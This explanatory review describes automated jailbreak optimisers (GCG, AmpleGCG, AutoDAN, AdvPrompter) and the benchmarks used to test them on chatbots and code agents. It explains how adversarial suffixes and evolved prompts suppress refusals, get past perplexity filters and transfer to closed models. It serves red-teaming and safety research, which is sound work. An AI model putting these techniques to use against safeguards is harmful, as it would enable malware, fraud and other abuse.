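# Automated jailbreak prompt optimisers on general and coding requests: GCG, AmpleGCG, AutoDAN and AdvPrompter

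## What jailbreak optimisers do and how they are tested

Developers train large language models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with fraud, weapons or malicious software. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with such a request anyway. People wrote the earliest jailbreaks by hand. A jailbreak optimiser is a program that searches for jailbreak text automatically, guided by a numerical score. Researchers use optimisers to measure how well safety training resists jailbreaks.

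Four optimisers recur in this research. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), which searches for an adversarial suffix, text added after a request to make refusal less likely. AmpleGCG, AutoDAN and AdvPrompter followed within about a year. Early tests mostly gave chatbots general requests in plain English. Language models now also write software and often run it, and results from chat may or may not carry over to that work.

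### How refusal works, and why wording can undo it

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. In the notation of Zou and colleagues, $x_{1:n}$ stands for the first $n$ tokens and the model supplies $p(x_{n+1} \mid x_{1:n})$. The probability of a whole continuation of $H$ tokens is then a product:

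$$p(x_{n+1:n+H} \mid x_{1:n}) = \prod_{i=1}^{H} p(x_{n+i} \mid x_{1:n+i-1})$$

The probability that a reply starts with a given opening is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 give 0.36. Anyone who can read the model's probabilities can therefore calculate how likely a particular refusal or agreement is, and an optimiser can use the result as its score. Each token's probability depends on all the text before it, so a few extra tokens in the request can change the first word of the reply, which in turn affects everything after it.

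Refusal training comes after a model has learned to continue text in general. Developers give the model sample refusals to imitate, then reward it for replies that raters prefer, which makes refusals more probable after requests that look harmful. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes the traditional form of this training as a binary decision between complying in full and declining. Phrasing can change that decision. In the paper's example, OpenAI's o3 model answered a request for technical information about setting off pyrotechnics when it read like an engineering exercise, but refused a slightly blunter request for the same information.

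Part of the explanation is that refusal training mostly changes how replies begin. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open model from Meta, and found that 96.1% of its replies opened with one of two stock refusal phrases. The version of the model without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. When the researchers fixed the first words of its reply as a refusal, that rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. They also supplied safety-trained models with the opening tokens of a harmful answer. As they supplied more tokens, the rate at which the models completed the answer rose from near zero to over 50%. This is why many optimisers, including GCG, target only the first words of the reply.

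While a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, and a "direction" is a particular pattern in them. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) identifies one such pattern that is strong when a model is about to refuse. Its experiment on suffixes used 128 harmful instructions and a small chat model, Qwen 1.8B. The pattern stayed strong when random text followed the instruction, so adding just any text does not have the same effect as an adversarial suffix. After an effective adversarial suffix, the pattern nearly vanished and the activations looked much like those for harmless requests. The experiment covers only one suffix on one small model, so other suffixes may work differently.

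Later work suggests the same thing. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) reports an experiment that switched off the neurons two models most needed for reasoning. The models' reasoning scores dropped but their scores on a safety task hardly changed, which suggests that they did not rely on reasoning to refuse. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that in some model families the decision to refuse depends on a narrow signal of harm, even though the model represents much more about what is wrong with the request. An input that hides this signal can therefore avoid a refusal while the model still represents what the user wants.

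Developers have been changing how they train models. Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-5 with a method they call safe-completions, which judges the safety of the reply instead of the request. In the reinforcement learning stage, each reply gets a safety score $s$ and a helpfulness score $h$, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is $h \cdot s$. A seriously unsafe reply therefore gets no reward, however useful it is, while a harmless reply that offers general guidance can get a high one. This makes jailbreaks harder to count, because a model may now neither refuse nor do what the user asked.

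### Access, transfer and the basic measures

The model or agent under attack is the target model. An optimiser often searches on another model, called the source model. The choice depends largely on access. With white-box access, the researcher has the model's weights, the numbers set during training, and can compute gradients from them. A gradient estimates how the score would change if the input changed slightly, so the optimiser can use it to choose which replacements to try. Anyone can get white-box access to an open model by downloading it. The companies behind most commercial models only let users send text and receive a reply.

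Researchers can get around the restriction through transfer, which means optimising text on an open source model and sending the result to the closed target. Zou and colleagues optimised suffixes on the open models Vicuna and Guanaco, then tried them on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude and PaLM-2. Transfer is less reliable than a direct attack because the suffix has been fitted to a different model's probabilities.

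The usual measure of an optimiser is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test requests that count as successful attacks under the study's scoring rule. One study may count any reply without an apology as a success, while another may require a harmful answer that would be of some use, so ASR figures are comparable only if their scoring rules are. The refusal rate, which some papers call the rejection rate, is the share of requests that the target declines.

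Neither number means much without a no-attack baseline, which is the result when the same target receives the same requests with no jailbreak text. Zou and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 complied with 1.8% of 388 harmful requests when asked plainly and 47.4% when a GCG suffix optimised on Vicuna and Guanaco models was added, so the suffix accounts for nearly all of the 47.4%. If GPT-3.5 had complied with 45% of the plain requests, the same result would have meant that the optimiser added almost nothing.

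### What changes when the target is a code agent

A code agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a Python interpreter or a command line, that let it write, run and revise code. *RedCode* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes how the agent writes some code, runs it, reads the result or error message, and adjusts its next step over several rounds. An agent can install packages, open network connections and change files, so a harmful request may affect a real computer without anyone copying code from a chatbot's reply.

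For an attacker this is a mixed picture. The possible damage is greater, but the attack also has more ways to fail. A chatbot that starts explaining how to do something harmful has, under many scoring rules, already lost. A code agent has to produce a program that works and does what the request asked for. Guo, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *RedCodeAgent*, make this point in a study that ran all four optimisers against code agents, alongside an automated attacker of the team's own design. They sort the outcomes of cases that involve running code into three groups:

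- rejection, where the agent declines the request
- execution failure, where it does not decline but the requested effect does not occur
- attack success, where the effect does occur.

The share of requests that are neither rejected nor carried out can be large. With no jailbreak text, OpenCodeInterpreter, an open-source code agent and one of the targets tested, rejected 14.70% of the requests in one test set and carried out 55.46%. The remaining 29.84% ended in execution failure. For a target like this, the refusal rate can fall without an equal rise in ASR, because requests can move from rejection to execution failure.

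Putting a model inside an agent can also make it refuse less often. In *RedCode*, Guo and colleagues gave nine models the same malware-writing tasks twice, once as plain models and once as agents with a compiler, feedback from a judge and several rounds of revision. All nine refused less often as agents. The difference was modest for most of them (GPT-4's refusal rate went from 13.8% to 11.3%), but GPT-3.5's rate fell from 87.5% to 30.6%. Claude Opus still refused 96.9% of the tasks as an agent.

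### The test sets

Most of the evidence comes from four collections of requests. The table gives the number of cases and the scoring rule for each. For the three coding sets, both are taken from *RedCodeAgent*.

| Test set | Cases | What the requests seek | How a success is decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 500 strings and 500 behaviours | Harmful text or help on general themes | Exact match for strings; a reasonable attempt to comply for behaviours |
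| RedCode-Exec | 810, in 27 risk scenarios | Code that does something risky when it runs | Scripts that inspect a sandbox |
| RedCode-Gen | 160 | Malicious software | A language model acting as judge |
| RMCBench | 182 | Malicious code from a written description | Absence of refusal keywords |

Zou and colleagues made AdvBench, the general-purpose set, for the GCG paper. It contains harmful strings and harmful behaviours. The strings average 16 tokens, and the attacker tries to make the model output one of them word for word. The behaviours are instructions, and an attack succeeds if the model makes a real attempt to follow them, which sometimes takes human judgement to decide. Both halves cover the same themes, including threats, discrimination, misinformation, dangerous advice and cybercrime. Because cybercrime is included, "general" and "coding" requests overlap somewhat, although AdvBench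 does not require any code to run.

The original release of RedCode-Exec, from the *RedCode* paper, had 25 risk scenarios and 4,050 prompts, because most scenarios appeared in both Python and Bash (a language for operating system commands) and each case was written as code, as a short summary and as a detailed description. The later study used 27 scenarios with 30 natural-language cases each. Fourteen scenarios come from earlier safety benchmarks for agents, and the other 13 come from the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of types of software security flaw.

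Because of that second origin, the set mixes requests for plainly destructive acts, such as deleting sensitive system files, with requests to run code that is merely badly written in a way an attacker could later exploit. In the original tests, agents were more likely to reject the risky operations on files and operating systems than the flawed code, probably because the danger in flawed code is harder to see. A high success rate on RedCode-Exec can therefore reflect requests that the model did not recognise as harmful and would probably have carried out without a jailbreak.

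Agents are scored in a sandbox, an isolated environment where harmful code can run without affecting anything outside it. The researchers set it up with the files, websites and processes that the cases need, and confirmed that the risky code could run there before giving any agent the task. After the agent finishes, a script checks the result, for example whether a file the agent was told to delete is still there. For tasks whose result appears on screen, the script searches the output for the expected content.

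RedCode-Gen, from the same 2024 paper, contains requests for malware written the way programmers specify ordinary functions, with a name, inputs and a description of what the function should do. It has 20 cases in each of eight categories, including ransomware, rootkits (which hide an intruder's presence) and adware. The original team noticed that models rarely refused requests in this format, even when they refused similar requests in ordinary sentences. In the 2025 study, GPT-4o rates the agent's code on a scale from direct refusal to complete and sufficient code. Incomplete malicious code counts as a success. People who rechecked the cases GPT-4o marked as successes agreed with it 90.5% of the time.

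To build *RMCBench*, Chen, Ning and colleagues (2024) collected descriptions of malicious programs from public code repositories and sorted them into 11 types, such as worms, spyware and phishing tools. The benchmark has 473 prompts, of which 282 ask for code from a written description. These 282 fall into three levels. Level 1 has 80 prompts with openly malicious keywords, Level 2 has 102 that describe what the code should do without such words, and Level 3 has 100 that add a human-written jailbreak template. Levels 1 and 2 together have 182 prompts, which matches the number of cases in *RedCodeAgent*.

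Without an optimiser, the average refusal rate across 11 models was 60.80% at Level 1 and 28.43% at Level 2, so removing the telltale words went along with a drop of roughly half in refusals. With the jailbreak templates at Level 3, the average rose to 36.18%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the templates suited ChatGPT-3.5, where refusals fell sharply, but the templates seem to have increased refusals in several other models.

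Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 label each reply. The 2025 study instead searched replies for a list of refusal phrases and counted a reply with none of them as a success. This method is quick, but its results depend on which phrases are on the list. *From Threat to Tool* (2025) found that model families word their refusals differently. Llama models tend to open with "I can't", while Mistral models often begin by noting that something is important. RMCBench, scored this way, has no category for code that fails to work.

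### The question in dispute

Two studies from 2025 used these tools and reached conclusions that are hard to reconcile. In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran GCG directly on three open models, using AdvBench and a set of coding requests written by GPT-4o. They concluded that coding requests are easier to attack than general ones. In *RedCodeAgent*, Guo and colleagues sent optimised requests to code agents and found that these often did no better than the same requests without jailbreak text, and sometimes did worse. The two results leave open whether an optimiser's success on general requests predicts its success on coding requests, and whether either predicts what happens when an agent has to make the code work.

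## Optimisers that produce unreadable suffixes: GCG and AmpleGCG

Both of the 2025 studies in this dispute used GCG, which changes its suffix one token at a time to make the target model more likely to begin its reply by agreeing. The suffix usually looks like nonsense, a mix of punctuation, code fragments and stray words. Zou and colleagues published GCG in July 2023, and researchers still use it as a reference point. *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, treats it as the representative attack of its kind. AmpleGCG, from 2024, is a language model trained on GCG's suffixes, and it writes new ones in seconds.

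### The score GCG tries to lower

GCG's score is a loss, which is low when the target is likely to open its reply with a particular sentence. Zou and colleagues define it as

$$\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n}) = -\log p(x^{\star}_{n+1:n+H} \mid x_{1:n})$$

Here $x_{1:n}$ is the model's full input, including the request and the suffix, and $x^{\star}_{n+1:n+H}$ is the $H$-token opening the attacker wants. The opening is an affirmative sentence that repeats the request, such as "Sure, here is how to...". The three-token opening in the earlier example, with a probability of 0.36, has a loss of about 1.02 (using natural logarithms). If a change to the suffix raises the first token's probability from 0.5 to 0.9, the loss falls to about 0.43. A loss of zero would mean the model was certain to begin this way.

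The formula does not include the rest of the answer. Zou and colleagues considered using a complete harmful answer as the target but gave two reasons against it. Many answers would satisfy the request, and the one the researcher writes may be one the model would rarely produce. A complete answer also fits only one request, and they wanted a suffix that worked on many.

An opening avoids both problems, but only if the model continues as it began. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, June 2023) had already reported that a model which began its reply with harmful text went on producing it without further interference.

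This fits the later finding by Qi and colleagues that refusal training mostly changes how replies begin. They also compared the probabilities that models gave to harmful answers before and after safety training, and found much smaller differences after the first few tokens. The training methods make this likely. People who write sample replies have little reason to write one that starts by helping with a crime and then refuses. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces the harmful opening that would be penalised.

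Repeating the request in the target sentence keeps the reply on topic, at least at the start. Earlier work on attacks through images found that targeting only the first token was often enough. With text, though, a suffix can make the model begin with "Sure" by changing the subject. Zou and colleagues give the example of a suffix that tells the model to forget the request and tell a joke.

### Why text is harder to optimise than an image

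An image is a grid of numbers, and each number can change by a tiny amount. If the gradient shows that darkening a pixel slightly would lower the loss, the attacker darkens it slightly, recalculates the gradient and continues. A vocabulary has no token partway between "cat" and "dog", so an attacker working with text has to replace a whole token or leave it alone. Trying every combination is not practical because, with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a suffix of just two tokens has about a billion possible forms.

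A partial workaround is to adjust embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a language model first converts its tokens, because these numbers can change smoothly. Zou and colleagues found it easy to build attacks this way, but the adjusted embeddings usually match no real token, and public chatbots accept only text. Two earlier methods, PEZ and GBDA, use smooth optimisation and still end with real tokens. In the GCG paper's tests, neither method got either of two models to output any of 100 harmful strings.

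Just before GCG, it was unclear whether text attacks failed because models were robust or because the attacks were weak. Carlini and colleagues tried two existing methods on Vicuna, and the better one produced toxic output in at most 8% of cases. To test the methods themselves, they set up cases with a known successful input, and the methods failed to find it. They also showed that small changes to an image could easily make models that accept images produce harmful text. They concluded that the text attacks were too weak to tell a safe model from an unsafe one, and conjectured that better attacks would work. The GCG paper, which Carlini and Nasr co-wrote, appeared a month later. By September, *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) described the discrete nature of text as "only a temporary roadblock".

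### A shortlist from gradients, then an exact check

GCG borrows its use of gradients from *HotFlip* (2017), which used them to fool text classifiers. A program can represent a token as a "one-hot" vector, a list with one entry for every token in the vocabulary, where the current token's entry is 1 and the rest are 0. Values between 0 and 1 don't correspond to any real text, but the model's arithmetic still works for them, so the program can calculate a gradient. The gradient estimates how the loss would change for each possible replacement at each position in the suffix.

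These estimates are rough because a gradient describes the effect of a very small step, and replacing a token is a large one. GCG therefore uses the gradients only to shortlist promising replacements. It samples randomly from the shortlist, runs the model on each resulting suffix to get the exact loss, and starts the next round from the suffix with the lowest loss.

An invented example shows why the exact check matters. Suppose that the vocabulary has three tokens, A, B and C, and that the current suffix is A A, with a loss of 2.0. Four single replacements are possible:

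| Suffix after the change | Loss estimated from the gradient | Exact loss |
|---|---|---|
| B A | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| C A | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| A B | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| A C | 1.5 | 1.4 |

Suppose also that GCG has time for only two exact checks. It shortlists the most promising change at each position, which gives B A and A C, and calculates both losses. B A had the best estimate but has a higher loss than the current suffix. A C lowers the loss to 1.4, which raises the probability of the desired opening from about 14% to about 25%, so GCG keeps A C. HotFlip, which trusts the best estimate, would have picked B A.

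*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) combined a shortlist with an exact check before GCG did. Its purpose was harmless, to find out what language models know without training them further. The program searched for words to add to a film review so that the model would fill in a blank with a word showing whether the review was positive. With the right additions, a model called RoBERTa correctly classified 91% of the reviews in a standard test. The best additions for that model were "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally". Like GCG's search, AutoPrompt's did not favour readable text.

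AutoPrompt differs from GCG only in that it chooses a single position before each round and tests replacements there, while GCG considers every position. In the example, if AutoPrompt chose the first position, it would compare B A with C A and end up with a loss of 1.8. The two methods take about the same computing time, because the exact checks use most of it and both methods can make the same number of checks. Zou and colleagues call GCG's change "seemingly minor" but found that it had a large effect.

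GCG always moves to the best suffix in the current sample, so it can still get stuck on one that no single replacement improves, even though a much better suffix exists. Tan and colleagues suggest that this makes its performance uneven across requests.

### One suffix for many requests

A suffix is called universal if it works on requests it was not optimised for. The idea predates chatbot jailbreaks. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) searched for short token sequences that would cause the same error when added to any input. One of their tests used a model that decides whether one sentence follows from another. The added tokens cut the model's accuracy from 89.94% to 0.55% on pairs where one sentence did follow from the other.

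To find a universal suffix, GCG adds up the losses for several harmful requests and looks for replacements that lower the total. Each request has its own target opening, but they all share the suffix. The sum can also include losses from more than one model, which is how Zou and colleagues made the suffixes they tried on closed models.

Later work found that even a suffix optimised for a single request often works on others. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) used GCG to make 1,200 suffixes for Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google, each fitted to one request. It tested each suffix on 741 harmful instructions, for a total of nearly 900,000 attempts. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the instructions, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%.

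To find out what the strong suffixes had in common, the researchers looked at attention, the part of a language model that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. Chat software inserts a few marker tokens between the user's message and the reply. When the researchers blocked attention from the suffix to those markers, nearly all of the successful jailbreaks they tested failed. When they copied the attention results at the markers from a successful attempt into a failed one, most of the failed attempts succeeded.

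At the last marker before the reply, GCG suffixes contributed over 1.5 times as much as other kinds of added text, including a handwritten jailbreak, while the harmful instruction contributed less than before. This effect tended to be stronger for more universal suffixes. It fits the earlier finding that an effective suffix nearly erases the internal pattern associated with refusal, since there is little to trigger a refusal if little information about the request reaches the point where the reply begins. Most of the detailed analysis covers one small model, although the team checked the main results on two others.

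### White-box results on Vicuna and Llama-2

Zou and colleagues tested GCG on two open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat. Vicuna's makers had trained it largely on ChatGPT's replies, while Meta had given Llama-2 much more safety training. The table compares the success rates of GCG and AutoPrompt on AdvBench, in per cent.

| Test | Vicuna, GCG | Vicuna, AutoPrompt | Llama-2, GCG | Llama-2, AutoPrompt |
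|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful strings, each with its own input | 88 | 25 | 57 | 3 |
| 100 harmful behaviours, each with its own suffix | 99 | 95 | 56 | 45 |
| 100 new behaviours, one universal suffix | 98 | 98 | 84 | 35 |

For the last row, the researchers optimised a suffix on 25 behaviours and then tested it on 100 others. The two methods perform almost equally on harmful behaviours with Vicuna, probably because both could attack it easily. GCG does better on Llama-2 and on harmful strings.

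On Llama-2, a single universal suffix surprisingly did better on requests it had not been fitted to (84%) than suffixes made for each request (56%). This is possibly because a suffix fitted to 25 requests at once cannot depend on the details of any one of them, and so comes closer to disabling refusal in general. The paper does not test this explanation.

These figures were a breakthrough in 2023, but they can change from one evaluation to another. When Liao and Sun (2024), in *AmpleGCG*, ran GCG on 30 AdvBench behaviours, they got a similar rate for Vicuna (93%) but much lower rates for Llama-2 (20% with individual suffixes and 23% with a universal one). Their scoring was stricter, since a reply counted as a success only if it contained no refusal phrase and a separate classifier labelled it harmful. The small sample and chance differences between runs may also have contributed.

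### AmpleGCG: learning from the successes that GCG discards

GCG tests a very large number of suffixes and keeps the one with the lowest loss. Liao and Sun checked whether this was the right one to keep by testing the suffixes that a search against Llama-2 passed through. Suffixes with lower losses were more likely to work, but some with low losses failed and many with higher losses succeeded.

The AmpleGCG paper traced the failures to the first word of the reply. The loss adds up every token in the target opening, so a high loss on one token can be offset by low losses on the others. Suppose the opening has ten tokens. With one suffix, the first token has a probability of 0.1 and the other nine have 0.99 each, for a total loss of about 2.4. With another suffix, all ten have a probability of 0.7, for a total loss of about 3.6. The first suffix has the lower loss, but the model will probably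 begin with some other word, such as "Sorry", and continue with a refusal. The nine high probabilities apply only if the reply has already started with "Sure". The second suffix will usually produce that first word, but GCG would discard it because its total loss is higher.

When Liao and Sun kept every suffix from the search and counted a request as broken if any of them worked, the success rate on Llama-2 rose from 20% to 77%. Part of the increase comes from having more attempts, so the two rates do not measure the same thing. On average they found more than 12,000 different working suffixes for each request they broke, so a developer cannot fix the problem by blocking the few that researchers publish.

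All these successes could also serve as training data. Liao and Sun ran the search on 445 AdvBench requests and kept the 318 for which they had working suffixes against both Llama-2 and Vicuna. They then trained a language model, AmpleGCG, on about 58,000 pairs of a request and a suffix that had worked on Llama-2. Given a new request, AmpleGCG writes suffixes for it without gradients or search. Using it therefore does not require white-box access to the target, although collecting the training data did.

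For 100 test requests, searching for one suffix per request took 122 hours, while generating 200 per request with AmpleGCG took six minutes. At least one of the 200 worked on Llama-2 for 99% of the requests. AmpleGCG did equally well on 100 harmful questions from another source, which differed from AdvBench in wording and topic.

The 99% figure depends on trying 200 suffixes per request. On average only about 11 of them worked, so a single suffix from AmpleGCG would usually have failed. The test set also made ordinary GCG look weaker than a random selection would have, because Liao and Sun picked 56 of the 100 requests from those that the request-by-request search could not break. On those 56, AmpleGCG succeeded with 96% when it had 100 attempts at each, while a pool of 257 universal suffixes from GCG reached 80%. Much of AmpleGCG's advantage over ordinary GCG therefore seems to come from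 having many varied suffixes to try, and a smaller part from tailoring them to the request.

### What AmpleGCG-Plus changed

Later in 2024, an overlapping team retrained the generator with the same overall method but different training data (Kumar, Liao and colleagues, 2024, *AmpleGCG-Plus*). They used every suffix that passed a stricter check for success, rather than a sample of the successful ones, and the number of training pairs grew from about 58,000 to about five million.

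The stricter check was needed because the old classifier had accepted many replies that were not harmful. In one case, Llama-2 answered a request for bomb-making instructions with a list of words it was not allowed to use, and the classifier marked this as a success. With 100 suffixes for each request, the original AmpleGCG scored 93% on Llama-2 under the old classifier alone, but 81% when a second, stricter classifier had to agree. AmpleGCG-Plus scored 90% under this joint rule. With 200 suffixes, both versions scored 99% under the old classifier, but under the joint rule the original scored 90% and AmpleGCG-Plus scored 95%.

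Kumar and colleagues also found that pre-training on ordinary language made a generator better at producing nonsense suffixes. In their preliminary test, a generator that started from a pre-trained model reached 96%, against 74% for one with the same design and data that was trained from scratch. They suggest that pre-training helps the generator to group similar requests and match them with similar suffixes. Both generators also had some success against closed models, though rates varied widely between models.

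### An agreeable opening is not a useful answer

GCG's loss covers only the opening of the reply, so the rest may be useless. In *AdvPrefix*, Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happens. They ran GCG on Llama-2, Llama-3, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2 with 50 very harmful requests and labelled 800 replies by hand. They counted a reply as a success only if it was complete, on topic, detailed and realistic. About 90% of the attacks on each model failed.

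Llama-2 mostly refused outright, while Gemma-2 rarely refused but almost always gave an answer that stopped short or did not address the request. In one example, a reply to a request about planting a bomb began with the desired sentence, then gave advice about sowing seeds. Automatic scoring often counted such replies as successes. On Gemma-2, the true success rate was 10%, but existing classifiers gave estimates of up to nearly 40%.

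Attacks with lower losses had fewer refusals but more incomplete and off-topic answers, and the failure rate stayed above 80%. Zhu and colleagues then inserted the desired opening into the reply themselves, which has the same effect as a loss of zero. Direct refusals disappeared, but most of the answers were still failures. These answers failed after the desired opening, whereas in the cases Liao and Sun found, the model never produced it.

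Ben-Tov and colleagues, however, found that GCG suffixes can do more than produce the agreeable opening that the loss targets. They too supplied this opening in advance, and the models gave harmful answers more often with a GCG suffix than with a meaningless string in its place. Blocking the suffix's influence still made most of these attacks fail. GCG therefore does sometimes find a suffix that weakens refusal throughout the reply, but only by accident, because the search can't distinguish such a suffix from one that produces a "Sure" with no harmful answer after it.

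The value of the opening also depends on how developers train their models. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares a common training method, which uses pairs of preferred and rejected replies, with a version that introduces the training material in stages. Between the 20th and 100th tokens of unsafe replies, the staged version lowered the tokens' probability 2.7 times as strongly on average. Models trained in stages were also harder to attack by supplying the first words of a harmful answer, so getting a model to say "Sure" will be less useful to attackers if such training spreads.

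GCG's more recent results are mixed. Tan and colleagues tested it on general requests, with GPT-4o judging the replies, and recorded success rates of 62.6% on a model with 0.5 billion parameters, 39.9% on one with 1 billion and 4.0% on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI with about 20 billion. They ran relatively short searches to save computing time, so longer ones might have done better. The three models also come from different companies and had different safety training, so it is hard to attribute the decline to size alone.

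An agreeable opening may be even less likely to lead to success with code agents, because they have to produce a working program and GCG's loss does not measure whether the code is finished or runs.

### Text that looks abnormal

The suffixes work partly because they look odd. Kumar and colleagues point out that developers collect their safety training data in natural language. People do not write strings of brackets, half-words and formatting commands, so models get little training in refusing requests that contain them. However, Zou and colleagues found some suffixes with readable fragments that roughly amounted to an instruction to begin the reply with "Sure", although the search had started from meaningless text.

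The same oddness makes the suffixes easy to detect. A filter that measures how improbable a text is can flag most of them. Developers can also block a universal suffix as soon as they know about it. AmpleGCG avoids this kind of blocking by generating new suffixes for each request, but they look just as strange.

A strange suffix can also lead the target model to answer the wrong question. In one false success that Kumar and colleagues collected, the request was for a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and the suffix contained fragments of code. Llama-2 explained what a regular expression (a pattern for searching text) would match instead of addressing the botnet. This mistake could be more common with coding requests, where stray brackets and commands can easily look like part of the task.

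## Optimisers that produce readable prompts: AutoDAN and AdvPrompter

GCG's suffixes look so strange that a simple filter can catch most of them. Two later methods produce text that reads more like what a person would type. AutoDAN, from October 2023, starts with a handwritten jailbreak and improves it through a search modelled on natural selection. AdvPrompter, from April 2024, is a language model trained to write a suffix for each request.

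Researchers usually measure readability by perplexity, which is low when a language model finds the text predictable. Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2024), in *AdvPrompter*, define the perplexity of a suffix $q$ that follows a request $x$ as

$$\mathrm{PPL}(q \mid x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{|q|}\sum_{t=1}^{|q|} \log p(q_t \mid x, q_{<t})\right)$$

where $|q|$ is the number of tokens in the suffix. If the model gives every token a probability of 0.1, the perplexity is 10, and if it gives every token 0.001, the perplexity is 1,000. The result depends on which model supplies the probabilities, so figures from different papers are often not comparable.

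### AutoDAN: a search modelled on natural selection

AutoDAN is named after DAN, or "Do Anything Now", a family of handwritten jailbreaks that ask a chatbot to play a character without restrictions. These prompts are easy to read, but people have to write them one by one, and developers can block them once they are public. In *AutoDAN*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) aimed to automate the writing while keeping the prompts readable.

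AutoDAN uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate prompts and produces each new generation from the better ones. To create the first generation, GPT-4 rewrites one handwritten jailbreak many times, varying the wording but keeping the meaning. The program then combines each version with the harmful request and calculates how likely the source model is to begin its reply with an affirmative sentence. GCG uses the same quantity, and the fitness score $S$ is GCG's loss with the sign reversed, so a higher score is better.

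The prompts with the highest scores pass unchanged into the next generation, which means that the best score can never get worse. The program fills the remaining places with the offspring of "parent" prompts, and it selects prompt $i$ as a parent with probability

$$P_i = \frac{e^{S_i}}{\sum_j e^{S_j}}$$

$S_i$ is the logarithm of the probability of the affirmative opening, so $e^{S_i}$ is that probability. A prompt that gives the opening a 40% chance is therefore four times as likely to become a parent as one that gives it 10%. The weaker prompt can still be chosen, which keeps variety in the population and may preserve a useful sentence from a prompt that fails as a whole.

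Pairs of parents then exchange sentences, and GPT-4 occasionally rewords one of the results. The search ends when the source model's reply contains no phrase from a list of refusals, or when the program reaches its maximum number of rounds.

### Sentences and words

Exchanging whole sentences barely changes the words inside them, so Liu and colleagues added a second level to the search to choose the words.

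At this level, each word gets the average score of the prompts that contain it. For example, if "story" appears in two prompts with scores of −2 and −3, its average is −2.5. If its score in the previous round was −3.5, the program averages the two and records −3.0, so that one unusual round does not change the score too much. If "tale" appears only in a prompt with a score of −4, "story" now scores better and may replace "tale" in other prompts. The program ignores very common words and proper nouns.

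This is a crude way to score a word, because the score also reflects everything else in the prompts where the word appears, but it seems to help the search. In the paper's comparison, a version that only exchanged and reworded sentences stopped improving after a while, whereas the loss of the two-level version kept falling.

### Why AutoDAN needs scores but no gradients

GCG uses gradients to shortlist which of tens of thousands of tokens to try at each position. AutoDAN builds its candidates from synonyms, GPT-4's rewordings and sentences already in the population, so it needs only one score for each complete prompt to compare them. Liu and colleagues also argue that gradients would be a poor guide here because they have no direct connection with the choice of words in a meaningful sentence.

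AutoDAN's search needs the probability that the model will begin its reply with a particular sentence. Most commercial chatbots return only text, so AutoDAN cannot search on them directly. In the paper's experiments, the search always ran on an open model, and the researchers then tried the resulting prompts on closed models.

### What the AutoDAN paper found

Liu and colleagues tested AutoDAN on the 520 harmful behaviours in their copy of AdvBench. The table gives two success rates for each model. The first is the percentage of replies that contain no refusal phrase. The second is the percentage that GPT-4 judges to essentially answer the request.

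| Method | Vicuna-7B | Guanaco-7B | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten jailbreak, unchanged | 34.2 / 33.9 | 36.2 / 35.4 | 2.3 / 3.5 |
| GCG | 97.1 / 87.5 | 98.1 / 97.5 | 45.4 / 43.1 |
| AutoDAN, sentences only | 97.3 / 95.0 | 98.3 / 94.6 | 56.2 / 58.5 |
| AutoDAN, sentences and words | 97.7 / 91.7 | 98.5 / 93.7 | 60.8 / 65.6 |

Every automatic method jailbroke Vicuna and Guanaco easily. Word-level optimisation made a clear difference only on Llama-2, and it slightly lowered attack success rates on the other two models, as measured with GPT-4.

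The handwritten starting prompt accounts for part of the result. When the search started from a plain instruction to answer every question, and used simple synonym replacement instead of GPT-4's rewordings, the success rate on Llama-2 was 27.3%. Starting from the handwritten jailbreak raised it to 41.5%, adding GPT-4's rewordings raised it to 56.2%, and adding the word-level search raised it to 60.8%. The search also contributed a great deal, since the unchanged jailbreak worked on only 2.3% of the requests.

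AutoDAN's prompts had perplexities of 39 to 54, compared with 459 to 1,532 for GCG's and 23 for the handwritten original. With a perplexity filter, GCG's success rate fell from 97% to 39% on Vicuna and from 45% to zero on Llama-2, while AutoDAN's rates did not change.

The prompts also transferred better between models than GCG's suffixes. Those optimised on Llama-2 worked on Vicuna for 72.9% of requests, compared with 13.7% for GCG. The handwritten jailbreak already worked on Vicuna for about a third of requests, so some of this success needed no optimisation. On an early version of GPT-3.5, the handwritten jailbreak succeeded only 0.4% of the time, while AutoDAN's prompts optimised on Llama-2 reached 65.8%. Both AutoDAN and GCG stayed below 1% on GPT-4. Liu and colleagues suggest that GCG's suffixes fit the source model too closely, and that a meaningful prompt exploits weaknesses that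 many models share.

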